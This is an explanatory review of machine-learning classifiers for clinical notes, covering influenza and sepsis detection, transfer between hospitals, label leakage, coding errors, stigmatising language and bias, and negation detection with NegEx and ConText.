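A full emergency department report contains far more information than a chief complaint. *Comparison of machine learning classifiers for influenza detection* (López Pineda, Ye and colleagues, 2015) used reports from four Pittsburgh hospitals to compare seven trained classifiers with a model that experts had built by hand. The parser Topaz first searched each report for 31 findings, such as fever and muscle aches, and recorded each one as recent, as absent or long-standing, or as not mentioned.

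The researchers trained the classifiers on 468 patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza and 29,004 other patients, all of whom had visited in July or August. The test set contained 176 confirmed cases and 1,620 other patients, whom the researchers picked at random from visits between September 2010 and December 2011.

Naive Bayes, logistic regression and a small neural network all reached an AUC of 0.93 when the researchers treated unmentioned findings as absent. Naive Bayes had or tied for the highest AUC with this approach and with the two others they tried. The abstract gives a range of 0.88 to 0.93 for the trained classifiers, but the full results go down to 0.84. The experts' model scored between 0.80 and 0.87. Naive Bayes took 0.05 seconds to train and the neural network took 269, so a hospital would have had little reason to choose the more complicated method.

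López Pineda and colleagues also measured how accurate the predicted probabilities were, using a Brier skill score. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means they are no better than giving every patient the average risk. Naive Bayes scored 0.35 and logistic regression 0.39. When the researchers retrained naive Bayes on equal numbers of patients with and without influenza, its AUC stayed at 0.93, but its skill score fell to 0.08. Only about 10% of the test set had influenza, so the retrained classifier probably started from far too high a prior.

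The choice of comparison patients affected the AUC. In a preliminary study, the same group had reported AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but the comparison patients had all come in July. Few people have a cough and a fever in summer, so these patients were easy to tell apart from influenza patients. López Pineda and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the earlier results. Even the newer figures may overstate how well the classifiers work, because the 31 findings included the doctor's own suspicion of influenza.

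### What text adds to vital signs

Sepsis is a severe form of infection that needs early treatment, so hospitals want to identify patients at risk as soon as they arrive. Horng, Sontag and colleagues (2017) tested how much the triage nurse's text adds to measurements such as temperature and heart rate in *Creating an automated trigger for sepsis clinical decision support*. They used 230,936 visits to one Boston emergency department, 14% of which ended with a discharge code for an infection. Their main classifier was a support vector machine, which chooses a weight for each word to best separate visits with an infection code from those without.

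| Information available | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs, age, sex and urgency | 0.67 | 56% | 68% | 22% |
| The same, plus the chief complaint | 0.83 | 75% | 75% | 32% |
| The same, plus the nurse's assessment | 0.86 | 78% | 79% | 38% |

Most of the improvement came from the few words of the chief complaint. Vital signs were a weak guide. Patients with an infection were on average only 0.4 °F warmer than the others. In the text, "cellulitis" (a skin infection) counted in favour of infection, while words for a cut or a car crash counted against it.

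Horng and colleagues didn't correct any spelling. Their classifier gave the misspelling "abcess" in the complaints a weight of 2.05, slightly more than the 1.98 it gave "abscess". It was trained on almost 148,000 visits, so common misspellings appeared often enough for it to learn them as separate words. Olszewski's classifier had far fewer training examples and no smoothing, so misspellings reduced its accuracy more.

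The program predicted any infection, so the results don't show that it can recognise sepsis. "Sore throat" was among the terms that counted most strongly towards a prediction of infection. At the cut-off in the table, more than six in ten alerts would be false, which could lead staff to ignore them. Some discharge codes may also have been wrong, but Horng and colleagues considered it impractical to review more than 200,000 charts.

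Elkin and colleagues, cited by López Pineda and colleagues, found a similar benefit from longer text for influenza. They reached an AUC of 0.65 with chief complaints and 0.76 with full emergency department reports.

### When naive Bayes falls behind

Naive Bayes did worse in Boston than it had in the influenza comparison. Using all the text, it had an AUC of 0.83, against 0.86 for logistic regression and the support vector machine. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, reached 0.87. Horng and colleagues also tried replacing individual words with 500 "topics", groups of words that tend to occur together. The AUC of naive Bayes fell to 0.70, while the other methods had AUCs between 0.83 and 0.85.

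The two studies' results probably differ because their classifiers received different inputs. In Pittsburgh, a parser had reduced each report to 31 findings, while the Boston classifiers had a vocabulary of 15,240 words, many with overlapping meanings. Naive Bayes counts the evidence from such words twice. Logistic regression adjusts all its weights together to fit the training labels, so two words that usually appear together can share the weight that one would have had alone.

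A French study allows a more direct comparison. In *Natural language processing of radiology reports for the detection of thromboembolic diseases*, Pham, Névéol and colleagues (2014) looked for blood clots in 573 reports of CT scans from a Paris hospital. The reference standard was a physician's reading of the reports. They compared naive Bayes with maximum entropy, another name for logistic regression. Their main measure was the F-measure, an average of sensitivity and positive predictive value that is low if either is low.

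Given only the words of the report, naive Bayes scored 0.86 for clots in the lungs and maximum entropy scored 0.91. For clots in the deep veins, naive Bayes scored 0.57 and maximum entropy 0.86. Both methods found 89% of the reports that described a deep-vein clot, but only 42% of the reports that naive Bayes flagged were correct, compared with 84% for maximum entropy.

Pham and colleagues then added labels showing which diseases and body parts each report mentioned, and whether the radiologist had confirmed or ruled out the disease. With these labels, both methods scored 0.98 for lung clots. For vein clots, naive Bayes rose to 0.80 and maximum entropy to a perfect 1.00. But the test set had only 100 reports, and a physician had checked and corrected the labels. A hospital's software would have to produce the labels itself and would make some mistakes.

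Neural networks have the further advantage that they can take word order into account. *Chief complaint classification with recurrent neural networks* (2019) compared two such networks with naive Bayes and a support vector machine on 3.6 million emergency department records. The programs had to predict which group of diagnosis codes each patient would receive. Given the chief complaint, the better network had an F-measure of 47 out of 100. Naive Bayes with word pairs came last, with 39.

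The choice of text mattered much more than the choice of method. All four programs scored above 96 when they received the text of the discharge diagnosis instead of the complaint, but by then a clinician had already made the diagnosis. Results from the complaint also varied greatly by illness. The better network scored 79 for alcohol-related disorders and only 15 for influenza.

Simple methods can match neural networks on some tasks. In *Classification of psychiatry clinical notes by diagnosis*, Rubio-Martín, García-Ordás and colleagues (2025) used 12,921 psychiatric emergency notes from one Spanish hospital to test how well classifiers could tell anxiety disorders from adjustment disorders, in which the symptoms follow a stressful event. A single decision tree reached 96% accuracy. So did XGBoost, which builds many trees in sequence, and two versions of BERT, a type of neural network already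 trained on a large amount of general or scientific text. The researchers left the names of the disorders in the notes, which may explain why a decision tree did as well as the neural networks.

### Moving a classifier to another hospital

Most of these studies tested a classifier on notes from the same hospital or region that supplied its training data. Horng and colleagues found little difference between their training and test results, but both sets of data came from one department. They could not say whether another hospital could use the classifier unchanged.

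Early evidence on classifying chief complaints was fairly encouraging. During the 2002 Winter Olympics, a surveillance system in Utah used a naive Bayes classifier trained on data from Pennsylvania. A cursory inspection suggested that it worked acceptably, although Olszewski wanted a proper experiment. Wagner and colleagues later reported that CoCo was as accurate in another region as in the one where it was trained. However, the accuracy of a keyword program for gastrointestinal illness varied between hospitals.

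Longer notes vary more in their layout and wording. Ye and colleagues, in *A study of the transferability of influenza case detection systems*, built one influenza detector at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and another at Intermountain Healthcare in Utah, then tried each at the other site. Each system combined a parser with a Bayesian network. The teams at the two sites started from the same list of 79 findings, but each wrote its parser using only local notes, and they were not allowed to communicate.

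The tests covered a full year of emergency visits, 238,722 in Pittsburgh and 182,386 in Utah. The table gives the AUC for two tasks, distinguishing influenza patients from everyone else and distinguishing them from patients who had tested negative for influenza.

| System | Where tested | Influenza or anything else | Influenza or a negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Pittsburgh | 0.95 | 0.77 |
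| Pittsburgh | Utah | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Utah | Utah | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Utah | Pittsburgh | 0.87 | 0.62 |

The Pittsburgh system performed almost as well in Utah as it had in Pittsburgh, and at least as well as the system built in Utah. The Utah system's performance dropped considerably more when it was moved to Pittsburgh. Ye and colleagues first retrained the Utah system's Bayesian network on Pittsburgh patients while keeping the Utah parser. This made the main result slightly worse, lowering the AUC from 0.87 to 0.84. When they instead replaced the Utah parser with the Pittsburgh one, the AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.91.

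The problem was therefore mainly in the parser. In an unpublished check, the Utah parser found only 53% of the findings in Pittsburgh's notes. Many of its rules applied only to particular sections of a note, and Pittsburgh's notes probably had different headings and formats. The Pittsburgh parser mostly ignored sections and applied its rules to the whole note. A hospital that buys such a system should check the parser on a sample of its own notes before paying for retraining.

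Ye and colleagues nevertheless recommend training the network locally, because local training did better in a wider analysis of all the combinations. Their direct comparisons give little support for this, since retraining didn't improve the Pittsburgh system in Utah either.

Even the system with the best result in the table would produce many false alarms. Only 339 of the Pittsburgh visits, about 1 in 700, were laboratory-confirmed influenza. If the system wrongly flagged 1% of the other visits, it would raise about 2,400 false alarms that year. Some of those patients might have had influenza, because the study counted anyone without a test as not having it.

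The high AUCs also depended on waiting for more notes. With only the notes available on the day the patient arrived, the Pittsburgh system had an AUC of 0.80 at its own hospitals and 0.65 in Utah. On the harder task, the Utah system had an AUC of 0.48 in Utah, no better than chance. By the next day, both systems had an AUC of at least 0.90 on the main task at their own sites. A one-day delay matters little for tracking an influenza season, but it rules out using the system to decide who needs a test on arrival.

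Classifiers for other diseases have lost similar amounts of accuracy at new hospitals. Ye and colleagues cite a study by Carroll and colleagues of a rheumatoid arthritis classifier that had an AUC of 0.97 at the hospitals where it was developed. After the researchers adjusted for differences in how much each site recorded, its AUC was 0.95 at Vanderbilt University and 0.92 at Northwestern University.

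A system can also lose accuracy while staying in the same hospital, because the staff and their vocabulary change. *Evaluation of syndromic algorithms for detecting patients with potentially transmissible infectious diseases* describes a hospital program that searches emergency records for medical terms. Its developers found that detection could vary with the words staff used, and expected to keep revising the program as new terms and acronyms appeared.

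Systems that use codes instead of text also have this problem. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* describes a German surveillance system that identifies cases from coded complaints and diagnoses. The system's developers couldn't reuse an earlier project's definitions, partly because those relied on a triage coding system missing from their data.

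## Does the classifier diagnose, or repeat what the clinician already suspected?

In their influenza comparison, López Pineda and colleagues ranked 31 findings from reports by likelihood ratio. The strongest evidence of influenza was "nasal swab taken", and the rest of the top five were "lab confirmed flu", "influenza-like illness", "suspected flu" and "viral syndrome". Fever came ninth and cough tenth. Staff usually take a swab because someone already suspects influenza, whereas a patient can have a fever without anyone suspecting it. The parser also counted the doctor's discharge diagnoses as current findings.

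This is label leakage, the presence in a classifier's input of information that gives away the answer. "Lab confirmed flu" is the plainest case, because a laboratory test was also the study's reference standard. The swab is a less obvious case. Every influenza patient in the study had a laboratory test, since a positive result defined a case, but most of the comparison patients, who were sampled from other visits, probably had none. A classifier could therefore score well by identifying who had been swabbed. Ye and colleagues' results from the same hospitals fit this explanation, since their system's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.77 when the comparison patients had all tested negative. Those patients' symptoms were also more like those of influenza patients, so leakage may account for only part of the drop.

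In the invented note about the feverish teacher, "fever" and "cough" gave a 57% probability of influenza, or odds of 12 to 9. Suppose the doctor adds "swab sent", which appears in 60% of influenza notes and 3% of others. Because the phrase is 20 times as common in influenza notes, the odds rise to 240 to 9 and the probability to 96%, although nobody has learned anything new about the teacher.

Repeating the clinician's suspicion does little harm when the classifier is used to count cases in an outbreak. A health department wants to know how many people have influenza, and doctors' suspicions are good evidence of that. They are also available sooner than laboratory results, which took an average of 1.1 days according to López Pineda and colleagues. The main risk is that doctors take more swabs after a news report, which would raise the count even if infections stayed the same.

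The 96% may be useless for advising the doctor who sent the swab, and it could even mislead the doctor if taken for an independent second opinion.

### What the staff knew when they wrote the note

Whether a classifier can fairly use a piece of text depends on when it must answer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* defines an information leak as information in the training data that would not be available when the model is in use. One of its examples is a sepsis model whose training records show that staff had already started antibiotics.

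In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much such hindsight can inflate a score. They trained models to predict which hospital patients would die, using only the diagnosis codes that coders finalise after discharge. Across 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, 2% of which ended in death, the best model reached an AUC of 0.976, higher than that of published models that used far more information about each patient. Its most predictive codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which nobody could have entered in time for a useful prediction.

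The mistake is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies based on this hospital's public database. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 used that admission's own codes, despite a warning against this in the database's documentation.

Discharge summaries cause the same problem in prose, because the people who write them know how the stay ended and usually name the diagnosis. This is probably why the neural network described earlier did so much better with the text of the discharge diagnosis than with the chief complaint. Deleting the name of the disease helps only partly. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, asked language models to look for signs of cocaine abuse in accounts of hospital stays. They first removed every account containing the phrase "cocaine abuse", because that phrase would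 have made the task trivial, but the remaining accounts of male patients all still contained the word "cocaine".

Discarding late notes doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict which of 1,956 spine surgery patients would go home the next day. For the patients who did, the researchers kept only notes from the day of the operation. The model still relied heavily on words such as "discharge" and "dc", because surgeons had written things like "anticipate discharge tomorrow". When the researchers masked these words in the training notes and retrained the model, its probabilities became more accurate, but it found fewer of the patients who went home. Its AUC did not consistently improve.

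Cho and colleagues acknowledge that some of this wording records legitimate planning. Whether it counts as leakage seems to depend on who reads the prediction. A bed manager who has not opened the notes would benefit from knowing what the surgeon expects, but the surgeon already knows this.

Developers also need to be careful about which time they use. An entry written on Wednesday may describe Monday's examination. Even the flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" comes late, because coders add it after assigning the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored each item.

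### When the reference standard is wrong

Even without leakage, the diagnosis a classifier is supposed to match can be wrong. One source of error is billing codes, which often serve as the reference standard. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, coders typically record them for reimbursement and may omit a condition, exaggerate it, or code one that the doctors only considered.

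In *Characterizing the limitations of using diagnosis codes*, Guo, Morse and colleagues (2024) compared codes with laboratory results for seven conditions, including anaemia and kidney injury. They used admissions to a children's hospital in Toronto and to Stanford's children's and adult hospitals in California. On average, the codes had a specificity of 98% but a sensitivity of 20%. A code was therefore reasonably good evidence that the patient had the condition, but a missing code was very weak evidence that they didn't.

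The two children's hospitals also coded differently. Platelet counts were below the hospital's normal range in 18.0% of admissions in Toronto and 15.6% at Stanford, but staff recorded a code for low platelets in only 0.3% of admissions in Toronto and 8.7% at Stanford. A classifier trained on the Toronto codes would learn that almost no child has low platelets, and anyone testing it against those codes would count most of its correct alarms as false. Guo and colleagues suggest that differences between Canadian and American coding practice may have contributed. Codes can also change within one hospital when its coding policy changes. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* describes this as a likely weakness of labels based on discharge codes.

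Laboratory results are less open to interpretation, but they exist only for patients whom someone chose to test. Toronto did fewer tests per day than Stanford for each of the seven conditions. During Mexico's 2009 influenza outbreak, only 27% of 63,479 patients with an influenza-like illness had access to the standard laboratory test, according to a study that López Pineda and colleagues cite.

If developers leave out untested patients, the classifier learns only about people whom doctors already suspected of having the disease. If they count untested patients as healthy, as the influenza study did, they mislabel some sick patients, and the classifier partly learns who gets tested. The best remedy is to test a random sample of patients regardless of symptoms, but this is expensive and finds few cases of a rare disease.

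### What it means when a note doesn't mention a symptom

The software found no mention of muscle aches in the teacher's note. The doctor may have asked and not written down a "no", or may never have asked. Or the note may have mentioned aches and the software missed them. In a check on 122 reports, López Pineda and colleagues' parser found 78% of the recent symptoms and other findings that clinicians had marked, so some findings that seemed to be absent were in the reports.

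Doctors are more likely to ask about aches when they suspect influenza, so a note that mentions aches, even to rule them out, may come from a doctor who was considering it. Leaving them out can also be evidence. A code for a minor problem may instead be a sign of low risk. One of Ramadan and colleagues' models gave weight to a code for a scratched cornea when predicting death, and they suggest that staff record such problems when a patient is stable.

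López Pineda and colleagues compared three ways of handling unmentioned findings: treating the finding as absent, giving "not mentioned" a value of its own, or leaving the finding out of the calculation. Only the Bayesian classifiers could do all three. The table gives their AUCs.

| Classifier | Treated as absent | Own value | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Experts' network, probabilities relearned from data | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
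| Network learned with the K2 method | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Network learned with the EBMC method | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

In the paper's table, giving missing information its own value, instead of leaving it out, helped two of the four classifiers and hurt the other two. The table therefore supports neither the abstract, which reports that this improved three classifiers, nor the discussion, which concludes that missing information made no difference.

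For naive Bayes, the treatment of unmentioned symptoms barely affected the ranking of patients, but it did affect the probabilities. The Brier skill score was 0.35 with unmentioned symptoms treated as absent and 0.22 with them left out. For the experts' network, the score was 0.34 with unmentioned symptoms given a separate value and −1.72 with them left out. Leaving them out therefore looks like the worst option for anyone who needs a probability. Treating them as absent is a reasonable default for naive Bayes, at least in hospitals where doctors record symptoms in a similar way.

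### How clinicians' attitudes get into the text

Notes also contain judgments about the patient. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* describes three kinds of stigmatising language: labelling people ("substance abuser"), blaming them ("noncompliant") and presenting them as dangerous ("combative").

Estimates of how common stigmatizing language is vary widely. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that found it in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes across the major note types. Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, found negative descriptions in only 719 of 190,026 maternity notes. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in definition. In the maternity notes, 469,486 sentences contained a word from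 the researchers' list, but many were harmless, such as "patient was alert and cooperative". Some negative words are also medically useful. As Tabaie and colleagues point out, "agitated" may alert another clinician to low blood sugar or a lack of oxygen.

This language is more common in notes about some groups of patients than others. Tabaie and colleagues found that Black women had higher odds of a negative description after adjustment for other characteristics, and commercially insured women had lower odds. The review *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* cites a study in which doctors' notes on Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatising language or wording that cast doubt on the patient's account.

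Stigmatising language in notes may go along with worse diagnosis. *Stigmatizing Language, Patient Demographics, and Errors in the Diagnostic Process* (2024) covered more than 2,300 patients who had died or moved to intensive care within 48 hours of admission. According to The Hospitalist, such language appeared in the notes of 8.2% of patients with a diagnostic error and 4.1% of those without one. This doesn't show that the language caused the errors, but a classifier trained on these doctors' diagnoses would learn the wrong ones too.

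Removing a patient's race from the notes doesn't remove these differences. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) deleted explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at one hospital in Boston and one in New York, then trained models to tell Black patients from white ones. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. When 42 physicians read ten of the Boston notes, they were right 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing. A doctor checking a classifier's work would therefore be unlikely to notice that it was using race.

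Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical. Mentions of sickle cell disease and asthma, which are more common in Black patients, suggested that a patient was Black. Other clues are harder to justify. "Reddened", "pale" and "bruising" suggested a white patient, although nurses should look for all three in everyone. Adam and colleagues suspect that nurses may be missing these signs on darker skin, though their data can't prove it. If so, a note that doesn't mention bruising is weaker evidence that a patient has none when the patient has darker skin, and a classifier would miss the same injuries. "Demanding" appeared in the New York notes of 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of white patients. Deleting the 25 most predictive words for each race only lowered the Boston AUC to 0.73.

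To see whether this matters, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with invented treatment decisions, in which doctors treated white patients more often than equally eligible Black patients. A model trained on these decisions without data on race reproduced part of the bias. A 30-percentage-point gap in the training data led to a gap of nearly 10 points in the model's recommendations. The same could happen with any diagnosis that doctors have made less readily in Black patients.

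Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, tested removing stigmatising language from training notes as a remedy. They trained a neural network to predict deaths in intensive care, and its F-measure differed by 2.97% between Black and white patients before the removal and by 0.05% after it. However, their list of stigmatising words included "compliance", "habit" and "user", so they probably removed some neutral text as well.

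Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of general text, are affected too. Ahsan and Wallace studied two small models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Each had an internal feature that responded to mentions of Black patients, but also to cocaine use and, in at least one of the models, to imprisonment. When they strengthened this feature, the share of patients rated likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

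Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, gave nine newer models invented cases and changed only the wording. One version said the patient "still has 10/10 pain", and another said he "is insisting" on it. A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models towards less intensive treatment, and wording that expressed doubt had the largest effect. The patient's stated race, sex and age mattered much less. Asking the models to reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it, and having them first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well. The experiment measured treatment choices, so it is only indirect evidence of how such wording would affect a diagnosis.

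### Looking over the doctor's shoulder

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, tested how well models perform when given little more than clinicians' behaviour. They trained the models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals, using basic facts about the patient and the admission plus the items billed on the first day. The bills showed that a doctor had ordered a blood test, for example, but not its result. The models had no notes or vital signs. The table compares their AUCs with the best published results from full records.

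| Outcome | First-day bills | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the full records came from two other hospitals. The billing models also had less data, since a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour. Even so, they scored close to the full-record models. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders, inferring what clinicians suspect from what they do. They cite a related earlier finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count survived longer, on average, than patients with a normal count from a test that a clinician ordered at an unusual hour, such as the middle of the night.

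These were predictions of patients' outcomes, which depend partly on treatment. Diagnosis should depend less on what doctors do, but the influenza rankings suggest that diagnostic classifiers also use doctors' actions as clues. This can lead to bad advice when a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The doctor may rule the condition out while the model still reports a high risk because the test was ordered.

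A good reply to this criticism is that the suspicions in a record are often scattered. A triage nurse may mention a sick relative, a radiologist may describe a faint shadow on the lung, and the doctor who takes over at night may have read neither note. A classifier that combined the two would be useful even though someone already knew each fact. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest using such models to plan staffing, and comparing them with a program that reads a scan directly. If the doctor's actions imply a low risk and the scan program finds a high one, either the doctor or the program has made a mistake, and someone should look again.

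A high AUC doesn't show that a classifier helps an individual doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose that it should at least outperform a model that uses only records of what clinicians did. For influenza, researchers would build one classifier from swabs, suspected diagnoses and similar entries, then measure how much adding the rest of the note improves its performance. A stricter test would cut off each patient's record just before anyone first mentioned influenza or ordered a swab, run the classifier on what remained, and then test a random sample of patients for influenza, whether or not it had flagged them. To find out whether gathering suspicions scattered in the notes helps, researchers would have to show the alerts to some doctors and not to others, and measure which group reached the right diagnosis sooner.

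## Why does "denies chest pain" mislead a classifier?

Clinicians record many symptoms that their patients do not have. A doctor who suspects a heart attack asks about chest pain and writes down the answer either way, because a "no" is evidence too. These pertinent negatives can mislead a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words without regard to their order and so treats "denies chest pain" almost like a complaint of chest pain.

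### How often notes mention what is absent

In *Evaluation of Negation Phrases in Narrative Clinical Reports*, Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues ran a simple program over 42,160 reports that more than 2,000 physicians had dictated in Pittsburgh in July 2000. The program marked between 39% and 83% of the symptoms, diseases and other observations as absent, depending on the type of report. Radiology reports had the most negation, since radiologists often list what a scan did not show. The program marked chest pain as absent in 85% of mentions, pneumonia in 75% and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in 98%.

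These percentages are estimates, because a program counted the negations. Physicians who read 400 of the sentences agreed with 97% of its "absent" labels. Nobody checked how many negations it had missed, so the true share may be higher.

Clinicians used just seven phrases for 90% of the negations, including "no" for 51% and "denies" for 15%.

*Negation's Not Solved* (Wu, Miller and colleagues, 2014) reports much lower rates, from 4% to 21%, in four collections of medical text. The two studies counted different things. The Pittsburgh program counted only clinical observations, whereas two of the four collections also marked body parts, medicines and procedures. In one of those two, 53% of signs and symptoms were negated, but only 0.4% of body parts, which made up 40% of all the marked items.

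The other two collections marked only medical problems and still had rates of about 20%, so this can't be the whole explanation. One of them has only one marked phrase per sentence, so a sentence denying ten symptoms counts once. For a classifier that diagnoses from symptoms, the Pittsburgh figures are probably the better guide.

### Two patients with the same score

After "fever" and "cough", the odds that the teacher had influenza were 12 to 9, or 57%. Suppose that 10% of influenza notes report chest pain and 60% say the patient denies it, while 20% of other notes report it and 40% say the patient denies it. A bag of words registers only whether "chest pain" appears, which it does in 70% of influenza notes and 60% of others. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7/6, and the odds become 14 to 9. Every patient whose note contains "fever", "cough" and "chest pain" gets a probability of 61%, whether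 they report chest pain or deny it.

Counting patients shows what the classifier has lost. In the earlier example, 105 patients had notes that mentioned both fever and cough, and 60 of them had influenza. If chest pain is independent of fever and cough, both among patients with influenza and among those without it, the 105 patients divide as follows.

| Chest pain in the note | With influenza | Without influenza | Probability of influenza |
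|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Denied | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| Not mentioned | 18 | 18 | 50% |

A classifier that recognises negation gives a 40% probability of influenza to a patient who has chest pain and 67% to one who denies it. A bag-of-words classifier merges these two groups, in which 42 of 69 patients have influenza, and gives both 61%. That figure is correct for the combined group, so a check of the classifier's average accuracy would not reveal the problem. The error is largest for patients who have chest pain. Their probability should fall from 57% to 40%, but the classifier raises it to 61% because most of the training notes that mention chest pain are denials.

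A bag of words includes "denies" but doesn't show what the patient denied. "Denies fever, reports chest pain" and "reports fever, denies chest pain" contain the same words. Using pairs of neighbouring words helps only when the negation is right next to the symptom, so it doesn't link "denies" to "chest pain" in "denies fever, cough or chest pain".

Some systems exclude denied symptoms from further analysis, including one for German emergency medicine described in *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*. This avoids the worst error but wastes information. In the example, such a system would merge the patients who deny chest pain with those whose notes don't mention it, and give them all 60% when the right figures are 67% and 50%.

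### A list of phrases and a five-word window

Because clinicians rely on so few phrases, a short program can find most negations. Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues (2001), in *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries*, describe the best-known one, NegEx. It works through a note in four steps:

1. It splits the note into sentences, removes the punctuation and marks every finding or disease that appears in a standard medical vocabulary.
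2. It sets aside phrases that look like negation but aren't. "Gram-negative" describes a kind of bacterium, and "not ruled out" means that the disease is still possible.
3. It looks for trigger phrases such as "no", "denies" and "without". If a finding follows with at most five words in between, NegEx marks it as absent.
4. It does the same in reverse for a few phrases that come after the finding, as in "pneumonia is unlikely".

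In "denies chest pain", the trigger comes directly before the finding, so NegEx has no difficulty.

NegEx's developers tested it on 1,000 sentences from the discharge summaries of intensive care patients, with physicians' readings as the reference standard. NegEx marked 267 of the 343 absent findings as absent, a sensitivity of 77.8%. It wrongly marked 49 of the other 892 findings as absent, a specificity of 94.5%. The program it replaced had treated everything from the trigger to the end of the sentence as absent, which gave it a higher sensitivity (88.3%) but a lower specificity (85.3%).

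The overall specificity somewhat overstates how well NegEx performs. Half of the test sentences contained none of its trigger phrases, so it could not wrongly negate anything in them. In the half that did contain them, its specificity was 82.5%.

Many of the mistakes concerned scope, meaning which words a negation applies to. NegEx's five-word limit is too short for a long list such as "denies fever, cough, nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, headache or chest pain", where it would leave chest pain as present. The limit can also be too long, as when NegEx marked the swelling in "no cyanosis and positive edema" as absent. By the same rule, it would mark the fast heartbeat as absent in another of the paper's sentences, "The chest X-ray showed no infiltrates and EKG revealed sinus tachycardia."

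"Not" was especially unreliable, and only 58% of the findings that NegEx negated because of it were really absent. "We did not detect an infection" and "We did not treat the infection" have the same structure, and only the meanings of the verbs show that the second patient has an infection. NegEx can also miss an absence when the sentence has no negating word. It marked hepatitis as present in a patient who "received a Hepatitis vaccine", though that patient presumably doesn't have the disease.

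Missing even a small share of denials can distort a classifier's estimates, because denials are much more common than real cases. Of the 105 patients with fever and cough, 54 deny chest pain and 15 have it. If NegEx performed as it did in the test, it would miss about 12 of the denials and correctly label about 14 of the real cases. Nearly half of the 26 patients it labelled as having chest pain would then have denied it. A classifier trained on these labels would give those 26 patients a 52% probability of influenza, but the correct figure for people who really have chest pain is 40%. For patients labelled as denying it, the probability would be 66%, which is almost exactly right.

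### The mother's tuberculosis

The teacher's note also mentions tuberculosis, which the teacher's mother had. The note doesn't negate the term, so NegEx would list the disease as present. Its developers recognised that sorting conditions into only "absent" and "not absent" was too crude, and that a better program would also handle uncertainty, past illnesses and future possibilities.

Their answer was ConText, an extension of NegEx. *ContextD*, a paper on a Dutch version, explains that the program starts by assuming that every condition is affirmed, recent and the patient's own. Trigger words then change these assumptions. In "Mother treated for tuberculosis", the word "mother" assigns the disease to someone else. A trigger applies up to the end of the sentence, or up to a termination term such as "but" if there is one. This handles long lists better than a five-word window does.

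When Chapman tested ConText, it did well on negation and hypothetical conditions, but only moderately well on past illnesses and other people's conditions. Mentions of relatives are hard to interpret for a program that relies on trigger words. In a child's note, "mother reports cough" refers to the child's cough, but without a special rule the program would attribute it to the mother.

Researchers call this kind of information the assertion status of a condition. Many sort it into six categories from i2b2, a 2010 competition on clinical text. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compares several programs on the competition's test set. The table gives an invented example of each category, the number of cases in the test set, and the scores of two of the programs, where 1 is perfect. The first is a small version of the language model Llama that the team had trained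 on i2b2 data, and the second is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no such training.

| Status | Example | Cases | Trained Llama | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Three days of fever | 8,622 | 0.976 | 0.937 |
| Absent | Denies chest pain | 2,594 | 0.975 | 0.891 |
| Possible | Probably influenza | 652 | 0.759 | 0.692 |
| Hypothetical | Return if breathing gets worse | 445 | 0.911 | 0.677 |
| Conditional | Short of breath on stairs | 148 | – | – |
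| Someone else's | Mother treated for tuberculosis | 131 | 0.943 | 0.805 |

Both models did poorly on "possible", where people might also disagree about how much doubt a phrase expresses. NegEx scored 0.897 on absent conditions, slightly higher than GPT-4o, but that score seems to exclude the 24% of absent conditions it failed to match.

Kocaman and colleagues work for John Snow Labs, which sells the kind of software that won the comparison. The comparison also put GPT-4o at a disadvantage. The data licence forbids sending the data to outside services, so the researchers disguised the medical terms before giving the text to GPT-4o. The Llama model had also been trained on thousands of examples that followed i2b2's labelling rules. A much smaller neural network processed 100 cases in 3 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor and scored 0.907 overall, while the Llama model took about 294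 seconds on a powerful one and scored 0.962.

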